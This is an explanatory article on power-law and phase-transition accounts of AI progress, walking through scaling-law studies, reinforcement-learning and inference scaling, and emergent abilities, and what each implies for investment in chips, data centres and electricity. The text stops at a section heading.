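# Power-Law and Phase-Transition Models of AI Progress and What They Imply for Compute and Energy Investment

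## Two accounts of AI progress and why spending depends on them

Power-law and phase-transition models are two accounts of how artificial intelligence improves as developers spend more on it. In a power-law model, each gain of a given proportion requires multiplying computing power by a fixed factor, so a curve that fits past training runs should also fit the next, larger ones. In a phase-transition model, the process that produces the gains changes because developers adopt a new training method or AI systems take over part of the research, and a curve fitted before the change no longer fits after it. The difference matters to anyone who buys chips, builds data centres or contracts for electricity, because they pay years before they see a return.

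The same person can hold both accounts. According to the Axios article *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, the heads of the leading AI companies believe that bigger models of the same kind will keep getting better along known curves until one becomes good enough to improve itself. People who accept the first part of that belief can still doubt the second, or disagree about when it starts to apply.

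### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems at issue here are large language models. Each is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

The first stage of making a language model is pretraining, which produces a "base model". Developers feed the model an enormous amount of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers by more than 100 experts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's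 chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that pretraining creates.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards successful attempts. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, which makes rewards easy to produce. In other areas, developers rely on people to judge which answer is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

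Running a trained model to answer questions or do other tasks is called inference. A "reasoning" model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can generate many times more tokens than the reply alone contains.

All of this takes compute, a word that covers both the number of arithmetic operations and the stock of chips that performs them. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and that running the finished model, called inference, takes about two. Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A 1,000-token answer needs about 2 × 10¹⁴, so thirty billion answers would match the training run. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens each time, three billion would match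 it. The approximation leaves out some smaller terms, but it shows why inference compute can rival training compute once a model has many users.

Every one of these operations uses electricity. The chips turn it into heat, and the data centre needs more power to remove that heat. A pretraining run uses a great deal of electricity for a few months, whereas inference continues for as long as people use the model.

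### Loss, power laws and effective compute

Developers usually measure a model's improvement in pretraining by its loss, also called log-perplexity. They run the model on text it has never seen, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results over all the tokens. A lower loss is better. A probability of one half gives 0.69, a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, and certainty in the right token gives zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

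No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is not fully predictable. Nobody could know for certain which name a novelist will give the next character. The part of the loss above this floor is the reducible loss, and a power law relates it to compute:

L(C) = E + (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, E is the floor, C₀ is a constant that sets the scale, and α (alpha) is the exponent, which determines how fast the reducible part of the loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula had no E, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten before reaching zero.

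Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.9, which is close to what the fitted exponent implies.

| Compute (start = 1) | Reducible loss (start = 1) | Gain from the latest tenfold increase | Years from the start if compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | 0 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.810 | 0.090 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 4.3 |

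Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less. Halving the reducible loss would take almost four million times the starting compute. The returns shrink predictably, which is reassuring for an investor.

Loss is a limited measure of AI progress. It describes only the base model, so it leaves out whatever RL and long reasoning add. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, says this misses at least half the picture. It adds that outsiders cannot easily compare scores from models that use different training data or split text into tokens differently. Loss also does not show which skills a model has. The post quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

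Researchers also find better model designs and training procedures, which reach the same loss with fewer operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures this saving, and effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a company buys no new chips but finds a method that needs half as many operations, its effective compute doubles. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of tests even though OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), researchers from Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University tried to estimate how much progress had come from better pretraining methods and how much from larger models and datasets.

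Companies pay for physical compute, but effective compute also grows when research makes algorithms more efficient. Loss may therefore follow a power law in effective compute even as the relation between loss and the electricity bill changes.

### Why a power law can look like steady progress

The table seems to show progress slowing to a halt, while charts of AI progress usually show steady slopes. Those slopes are consistent with the power law, though readers sometimes take them as evidence against it. The charts generally plot progress against date, and compute has grown exponentially with time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about seventeen months, and the reducible loss in the example falls by about 7% a year, which is very nearly a straight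 line on a chart of loss against date. Such a chart doesn't show that each year's training run uses five times the compute of the last.

Readers can just as easily mistake a change in compute growth for a change in the relation between compute and loss. If compute grew only twofold a year, the reducible loss would fall by about 3% a year instead of 7%. The chart would show a trend break, meaning a date after which progress follows a different slope, even though the relation had not changed. A sudden burst of spending would have the opposite effect and make the loss fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines a break in OpenAI's loss record using a plot of loss against release dates, which cannot by itself identify the cause.

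This also helps answer the old objection, which Axios repeats, that every real-world exponential eventually flattens, as Moore's Law did when chips reached physical limits on shedding heat. The limits Axios suggests for AI include shortages of power and water and investors losing confidence. These would slow the growth of compute, but the power law could still hold even if companies could no longer scale up.

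### Three things people call a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change such as water freezing. Water changes little as it cools from 5°C to 1°C, but it turns to ice when cooled slightly further. Applied to AI progress, the term is an analogy. AI has no agreed equivalent of temperature, and no settled theory predicts at what point a transition will occur. Writers on AI also use the term for three quite different events.

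One kind of phase transition is the abrupt appearance of a skill as a model grows, often called an "emergent capability". Adding large numbers is a standard example, although performance jumped partly because users began prompting the models to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, but either way they can coexist with a smooth power law. The loss averages over every kind of text, and a model that abruptly learns arithmetic improves its predictions on only a small fraction of tokens.

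Another is a new method that changes the slope of progress, and reasoning models are the obvious candidate. The AI research group Epoch AI tested for such a change in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by fitting several curves to capability scores. One was a single straight line through all the models. Another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows for both a sudden jump and a new slope. Epoch AI acknowledges that "reasoning" is a label of convenience, because heavier RL, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. A change of this sort can happen just once, after which progress follows a new curve as regular as the old one.

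The third is research feedback, in which better AI does more of the work of AI research and so produces better AI. Unlike the others, it is self-reinforcing. Each improvement shortens the wait for the next, and the slope keeps steepening until something else becomes scarce. Clear research goals could be one limit, since goals are often ambiguous. Testing could be another, because it can take a long time to learn whether a supposed improvement really made a model better, however quickly an AI system proposed it. Outside evaluators have started to look for this loop inside companies. The evaluation organisation METR did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

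From outside, progress from a new training method can look identical to progress from research feedback, in which AI helps to develop better AI. In late 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models broke from their earlier trend, and many people credited AI agents that were helping with the company's research. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist asked why this could not be the same speed-up that OpenAI's models had shown a year earlier from large-scale RL on reasoning, arriving later at Anthropic. Both explanations fit the existing scores, but they imply different forecasts. If RL was the cause, the natural forecast is that the new slope will continue, whereas research feedback would make it steeper still.

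New methods and research feedback affect investment more directly than abrupt skills do. An unexpected skill may make a product succeed or fail. New methods and research feedback change how much progress a given stock of chips yields, and can change what the chips are used for, as reasoning models did when they shifted demand towards inference.

### The investment question

Chips, buildings and power plants are capital expenditure, so a company pays for them at the start and earns the money back, if at all, over their working lives. They also take time to build. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commentator who follows the chip industry, estimates in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that most of the build-out of a system Nvidia has announced for 2027 will not be complete until 2029. A power plant can run for decades, while newer chips outperform old ones within a few years, so a company planning a data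 centre uses one forecast to justify investing in assets with very different lifespans.

Under the power-law account, a company can predict fairly well what loss a larger training run will reach, but the curve doesn't show what the improvement will be worth. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to connect loss to value in *Three Observations* (2025). He first claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources behind it. This is equivalent to the power law if intelligence means the negative logarithm of the reducible loss, because every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same amount of intelligence. He then claims that the value of each equal step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and concludes that there is no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon.

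The conclusion depends on the second claim. Under the same scaling law, a company would stop investing if each step were worth the same as the last, because it would soon be paying ten times more for an identical benefit. If each step were worth twenty times the last, continuing would be worthwhile. Altman gives figures for the essay's claim about falling prices but none for the second claim.

Under the phase-transition account, even the technical forecast could be wrong in either direction. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments, which would make capacity bought early more valuable. But a much more efficient method might let a rival reach the same results with a fraction of the hardware. A company that buys too much is left with debt and idle equipment, while one that buys too little can't catch up until the next round of chips and grid connections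 arrives. Companies, their lenders and their utilities therefore have to decide now how much computing and generating capacity to commit to, before they know which account will hold when that capacity is ready or how fast the value of AI will have grown by then.

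## What controlled training runs show about returns to compute

The evidence for the power-law account comes from experiments in which researchers train many models, most of them far too small to sell, and vary mainly the number of parameters and the amount of text. The researchers fit a curve to the losses and extend it to compute budgets larger than any yet used. They usually want to find the best way to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text, which *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats as the core of the subject. Two such studies, from 2020 and 2022, guided how companies made that division for years. Loss fell smoothly with compute in both studies, but both contained errors, and correcting them greatly changed estimates of how much compute progress requires.

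### The 2020 experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on WebText2, a collection of about 20 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to, or roughly 23 billion tokens. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that store the vocabulary. By default each model trained for 250,000 steps, which comes to about 131 billion tokens, so it went through the collection several times. The team then fitted one formula for each thing that could hold a model back:

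L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, where D is the number of tokens in the dataset

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is compute in petaflop-days, divided in the best way

A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning, but the exponents determine how much scaling a given improvement requires. The third formula gives a loss of 2.66 at one petaflop-day. Halving that loss requires 2²⁰ (about 1.05 million) times as much compute, since (2²⁰)^0.050 = 2. A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

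Kaplan's team also concluded that most new compute (C) should go into larger models, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens only as C^0.27. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this looks odd because the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters, so doubling the data lowers loss more than doubling the parameters. Another of Kaplan's formulas explains the split. When text is plentiful and the number of training steps is the limit, the loss due to stopping early shrinks with an exponent of 0.76, ten times the exponent for model size. A few extra steps therefore remove most of that loss, and the remaining compute lowers loss more if it goes into parameters.

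OpenAI's GPT-3 followed this advice. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), a history of these revisions on a personal website.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different conclusion about how best to split compute between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analysed them in three ways.

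They first trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths each and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute. They then fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. On a chart of loss against size, every budget produced a valley, because a small model has too few parameters and a large one runs out of budget before it has seen enough text. The bottom of the valley marks the best size. Finally, they fitted a single formula to the final losses:

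L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is again the floor. The second term is the loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss from training on a limited amount of text.

All three analyses found that parameters and tokens should increase at about the same rate. With ten times the compute budget, the model would be 5.5 times larger and train on 1.8 times as many tokens under Kaplan's rule, while parameters and tokens would each increase by a factor of about 3.2 under Hoffmann's.

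The team tested the rule at full scale against Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of text. For about the same compute, the rule called for a model a quarter of the size trained on over four times as much text, so the team trained one and named it Chinchilla. It answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher. This was a demanding test of the rule because the compute budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine in the second analysis. It was a much weaker test of the loss formula, since comparing two models trained with equal compute doesn't measure how loss changes as compute grows.

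### The errors in both studies

Hoffmann's team attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team usually fixed the length of a run in advance and lowered the rate along a cosine curve to zero at the end. Halfway through such a run, the rate is still high, so the loss is worse than in a run planned to stop there. Using the halfway loss as the result of a shorter run therefore underestimates how well models train on less text.

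Diogo Almeida, who worked on training methods at OpenAI at the time of the 2020 paper, revived this explanation in a mid-2026 blog post, *Scaling Laws, Honestly*. The post reached a wide audience through a Chinese article, 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, whose headline claims that a bug in the original law had wasted a fortune in compute. According to the article, the fixed number of tokens and the falling learning rate together made large models look as if they had finished learning when they had not. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* reports that in the post Almeida asked only for a corrective note on the paper and admitted having missed the problem too.

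Almeida was right that the 2020 advice was wrong, but experiments had already ruled out the learning-rate schedule as the reason. Porian and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, changed one factor at a time and found that even a constant learning rate gave Chinchilla's split. They traced the gap to three other choices by Kaplan's team, which had left the output layer out of its compute count, given small models too long a warm-up period and used the same optimiser settings at every size.

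Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan's leaving out vocabulary parameters while studying small models. By Kaplan's formula, a model with one layer of width 8 has 768 parameters, but the table for its 50,257-token vocabulary adds about 400,000 more. In a model with 48 layers of width 1,600, the same table is only about 5% of the total. Leaving it out makes the smallest models look far smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does.

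Chinchilla's third analysis also had a fault. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two analyses implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The original fit's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the fault arose because they had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the fitting program stopped before finding the best values. The refit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, matching the other analyses.

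By then other researchers had used the faulty values. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling*, a web article about the replication, lists a study of how to balance training and inference costs, a study of carbon footprints, and the design of TeenyTinyLlama, a small open model.

### The cost of halving the loss

The Chinchilla formula has one exponent for parameters and another for tokens, while a company buying chips needs one for compute. At six operations per parameter per token, C = 6ND. With C fixed, a model with 1% more parameters has to make do with about 1% less text. At the best split, a small shift of this kind changes nothing, because the loss it removes from one term equals the loss it adds to the other:

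a × A / N^a = b × B / D^b

The two terms therefore stay in a constant ratio as the budget grows, and both shrink at the same rate. Call that rate C^(−α). For the first term to shrink this fast, N has to grow as C^(α/a), and for the second, D has to grow as C^(α/b). Since N times D has to grow in proportion to C,

α/a + α/b = 1, and so α = ab / (a + b)

This exponent is smaller than either a or b because extra compute has to be split between more parameters and more text. The unrounded values from Hoffmann and colleagues, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give an exponent of 0.155. The refit values, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658, give 0.178.

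| Fit | Quantity | Floor | Exponent on compute | Fall for each tenfold increase | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | none | 0.050 | 11% | 1,050,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible loss | 1.69 | 0.155 | 30% | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss | 1.82 | 0.178 | 34% | 49 times |

The last figure ranges from about 40 to about 60 if both exponents in the refit move up or down by one standard error.

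The first row of the table describes the whole loss, while the others describe only the part above the floor, which is small. The table therefore doesn't show that progress takes thousands of times less compute than Kaplan's team thought. For a model with Chinchilla's size and training text, the refit predicts a loss of 1.97, made up of a floor of 1.82 and a reducible part of 0.16 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). Using 49 times as much compute would halve the reducible part and lower the total to 1.90, a fall of 4%. At this scale, Kaplan's formula predicts a larger fall of 18% for the same increase in compute, despite its smaller exponent, because it has no floor. Under the refit, no amount of compute could halve the total, since half of 1.97 is well below the floor.

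Fitting a curve without a floor also produces a smaller exponent. On logarithmic axes, the slope of the total loss equals α times the reducible share of the loss. With the refit's values, that slope is 0.05 at around 10²⁰ operations, where 28% of the loss is reducible. This is towards the upper end of the compute that Kaplan's team used. At Chinchilla's budget, the slope falls to 0.014. The two studies used different text, so the match with Kaplan's exponent is only rough, but it suggests that Kaplan's straight line was part of a curve that flattens.

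Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they infer it from how losses level off. The refit's estimate has a standard error of 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's remaining reducible loss. Forecasts depend more on this estimate as models approach the floor.

The shape of the formula is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with one that combines the effects of parameters and data differently. On one large collection of runs, the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its errors far outside the fitted range were about three times those inside it. The alternative was much more accurate closer to the fitted range but hardly more accurate far outside it. Hoffmann's team had also noticed a slight curvature that its power laws left out. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla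 study's main results hold under sizeable changes to its inputs. Such claims are often hard to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 scaling-law papers, found that details needed to reproduce them were often missing.

### Loss over time when compute grows exponentially

If compute grows by a factor g each year, the reducible loss after t years is its starting value multiplied by g^(−αt), and therefore falls by the same percentage every year. With fivefold annual growth and an exponent of 0.15, the yearly factor is 5^(−0.15), or 0.79, so the reducible loss falls by about 21% a year and halves in a little under three years. Kaplan's exponent of 0.05 describes the total loss. Applying it to the reducible loss would wrongly give a fall of only 7 or 8% a year.

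Because the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage each year, it falls by a smaller amount each year. From a starting value of 1, it drops to 0.79, 0.62, 0.48, 0.38 and 0.30 over five years, while compute rises 3,125-fold. The first year reduces it by 0.21 and the fifth by only 0.08. On an ordinary chart of loss against date, the line flattens noticeably, even though compute keeps growing at the same rate and the power law holds exactly. If the line stays straight or steepens for long, as OpenAI's did in 2026, either compute is growing faster than before or the training methods are improving.

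Companies could run out of training text before they run out of money. Hoffmann's runs never used up their supply of text, and the formula assumes that fresh text is always available. Under the refit, a model trained with a thousand times Chinchilla's compute would need about 39 trillion tokens, compared with Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion. A company that increased its training compute fivefold each year from Chinchilla's level would reach that scale in just over four years.

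### Models that cost less to run

Chinchilla's rule minimises loss for a given training budget but does not include the cost of running the model afterwards. A smaller model costs less per generated token, so training it on more data can save money overall. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

The refit predicts that a model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 650 billion tokens, would match the loss of the 8-billion-parameter model with less than a fifth of the training compute. But the larger model needs about four times as many operations for each token it generates, so after about 11 trillion generated tokens, the smaller model has used less compute in total. These figures are only illustrative, because they apply the formula far beyond the token ratios it usually covers and Meta's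 text differs from DeepMind's. Still, a company with many users has good reason to choose a smaller model, even if a larger one would have reached a lower loss on the same training budget. The loss curve alone will then understate the return on the company's spending.

### Reinforcement learning has a ceiling

Much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at problems. Researchers usually measure the result as a pass rate, the share of correct answers. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it must eventually level off.

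Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before RL and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours on one AI chip), mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. It set aside 1,000 problems for testing.

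In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. Both forecasts were good, but they extended to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, whereas DeepMind's rule for splitting the compute budget had to work at almost 200 times the compute used for its fit. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

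As compute grows, the remaining gap to the ceiling shrinks in proportion to C^(−B), the same form as the reducible loss but with a far larger exponent. The exponent was about 2 for ScaleRL, the team's preferred recipe, so halving the gap takes only 1.4 times the compute. Going from half of the total gain to 90% takes three times the compute, and going from half to 99% takes ten times. RL on a fixed set of problems therefore improves results quickly, after which more compute adds little. The comparison with pretraining is loose, because a pass rate on mathematics problems covers much less than the ability to predict text of every kind.

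The larger model had a much higher performance ceiling, and it surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing outputs of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but also raised the ceiling. RL therefore makes pretraining and long reasoning more valuable and increases demand for both.

A company might not notice that it is approaching the ceiling. When B is 2, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute, and most of that range looks almost straight on a logarithmic axis. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can both approximate the same training process over a limited range. When they fitted such curves to early training and compared the forecasts with later results, the forecasts' accuracy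 depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested.

Their experiments also show that the gains spread unevenly. After RL on 48,000 mathematics problems, two models from different developers both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. A curve for one subject is therefore a poor guide to what the same spending will do for another.

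RL compute could grow quickly at first because it started from a low base. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the compute for its pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. A developer starting at 3.75% can raise RL compute about 27-fold, or less than two tenfold increases, before it matches pretraining. After that, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by more than five.

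### Paying for more thinking

A developer can also use more compute each time someone uses the model, by letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%.

Gains on a whole benchmark come much more slowly, because the problems differ in difficulty and the model almost never solves some of them. On the BoxNet reasoning task, the base model that Cheng and colleagues studied succeeded on 3.8% of single attempts and solved 34% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Going from 1 to 1,024 attempts takes ten doublings, so each doubling of inference compute added about 3 percentage points on average. After RL, the same model's scores were 9.9% and 51%, a gain of about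 4 points per doubling. These scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so a user would still need a way to recognise the right one.

RL can also make repeated attempts less useful. On mathematics, the trained models usually did better than the base model with one attempt but solved fewer problems when both had 1,024. They had come to favour fewer strategies. Across 240 questions from six benchmarks, one model's average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Part of the gain from RL is a high chance of producing, on the first attempt, an answer that the base model could already have found after many.

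The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that scaling is a very expensive way to make progress. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he reads Kaplan's curves as evidence of steeply diminishing returns, though many people in the industry treat them as a reason for optimism. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises his wider argument that progress will soon stall unless AI speeds up AI research or somebody finds a new way to scale. Scaling inference would not prevent this, in this argument, because its gains are also logarithmic. If each doubling of compute adds 4 points to a benchmark score, adding 40 points takes about a thousand times as much compute, and a benchmark that ignores cost will not show the added expense.

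The arithmetic is sound and also applies to pretraining, but whether the cost is too high depends on the value of the answer. The same LessWrong post accepts Ord's argument for widespread everyday use but doubts it where there are thresholds, as when a $100,000 query solves an open research problem that a $100 query can't. It also depends on the price of human labour. If a model does a job for $1 that a person would do for $1,000, its cost can rise a hundredfold and still be a tenth of the person's. Ord's argument is strongest for tasks where the model already costs nearly as much as the person and each further gain in reliability takes many more tokens.

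### Each curve belongs to one recipe

All these fits hold the training recipe fixed and vary the amount of compute, so they can't predict what a different recipe would do. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained it rounded numbers slightly differently. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve fitted before the change could have predicted the 0.52 ceiling correctly, but not the increase to 0.61.

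The ranking of training recipes can also change as compute grows. In the same experiments, small batches of problems gave better results early on, but large batches did better later. A laboratory relying on short runs alone would have picked the wrong batch size, which is why the team compares fitted ceilings as well as early scores. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay drawing on practical experience of training models, similarly warns against assuming that a bigger model with more compute will be better.

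Chinchilla was itself a new recipe. It used about the same compute as Gopher and got a better model mainly by dividing that compute differently, and no one could have predicted that gain from Kaplan's curve. Companies keep making such changes between model generations. OpenAI's 2026 loss record covers models built with different recipes, so its slope reflects both extra compute and better methods, and it can't confirm or refute an exponent measured with a fixed recipe.

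## Sudden gains inside a model and smooth curves overall

Scaling formulas predict a model's average loss over all text, but customers pay for particular skills, and some skills have appeared so abruptly that smaller models showed no sign of them. Researchers have seen abrupt learning both in commercial models and in networks small enough to train on one chip. They disagree about how much of the abruptness comes from the models and how much from the way people score them.

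### Benchmark scores that jump with scale

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues plotted test scores against training compute and collected dozens of these jumps, which they call phase transitions. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several tenfold increases in compute, then their scores jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters), so the threshold depends on the model family and its training data as much as on the skill.

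Each division of the compute axis on these charts marks a tenfold increase, so a line that looks vertical can span a large increase in compute. GPT-3 could do four- and five-digit sums only at 3.1 × 10²³ training operations, over 13 times the compute at which three-digit sums appeared.

The same paper shows the risk of forecasting from a flat line. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model without the suggested changes, using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and it beat chance. Greater scale was enough, but no one could have known that from the earlier scores.

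### Learning a rule long after memorising the examples

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer network with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The network saw half of the possible equations and answered nearly all of those correctly within 1,000 training steps. On the other half, it showed almost no sign of having learned the rule until about step 100,000 and approached perfect accuracy only near step 1,000,000. The team called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

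The improvement looks more sudden than it was because the chart has a logarithmic axis. It lasted from roughly step 100,000 to step 1,000,000, which is most of the run, and took a lot of compute. On a related task, when the network was trained on only 25 to 30% of the equations, removing another 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%.

Grokking may tell us little about large commercial models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic data, so it depends heavily on how the network is initialised and trained. Models in pretraining also usually have far more text than they can memorise. Still, the experiment shows that a model can progress towards a general rule while its test score stays flat.

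### A mechanism that forms early in training

Language models offer a better-understood case. They use components called attention heads, which determine what earlier tokens contribute to the current prediction. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Okafor" followed "Mrs" earlier in a text, the head raises the probability of "Okafor" when "Mrs" appears again. It relies on another head in a different layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The induction head uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and copy it.

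Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training at Anthropic. They measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th, which shows how well a model uses what it has already read. The difference was under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4, where it stayed. Induction heads formed over the same period. The change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which is rare.

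One-layer models, which can't build the two-part mechanism, made the jump only when the team altered the architecture so that a single layer could build it. Removing induction heads from small models also destroyed much of their ability to use context. The evidence for large models is only correlational. The timing of the jump may follow a rule. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in a simplified model that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples the time.

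### The scoring objection

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a task has L steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole task right with probability p^L. With 20 steps, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 increases the success rate from about 1% to about 36%.

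| Error rate per step | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1.25% | 78% |

The error rate halves from row to row, the kind of steady proportional gain that a power law describes, yet success on the whole task rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a 1.2% success rate has a better than even chance of scoring zero on 50 such tasks, which would make it appear to lack the skill altogether.

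Schaeffer's team tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As models grew, scores jumped when an answer had to match exactly, but rose smoothly when the team counted wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, the team found that even the smallest models beat chance. It also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

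This argument is strong when the goal is to forecast progress, but weaker when the goal is to judge how valuable a model is to its users. A customer who needs a 20-step task finished gets little from a model that reliably completes only 19 steps, so the all-or-nothing score may be the right one for that customer.

### Jumps that survive continuous scoring

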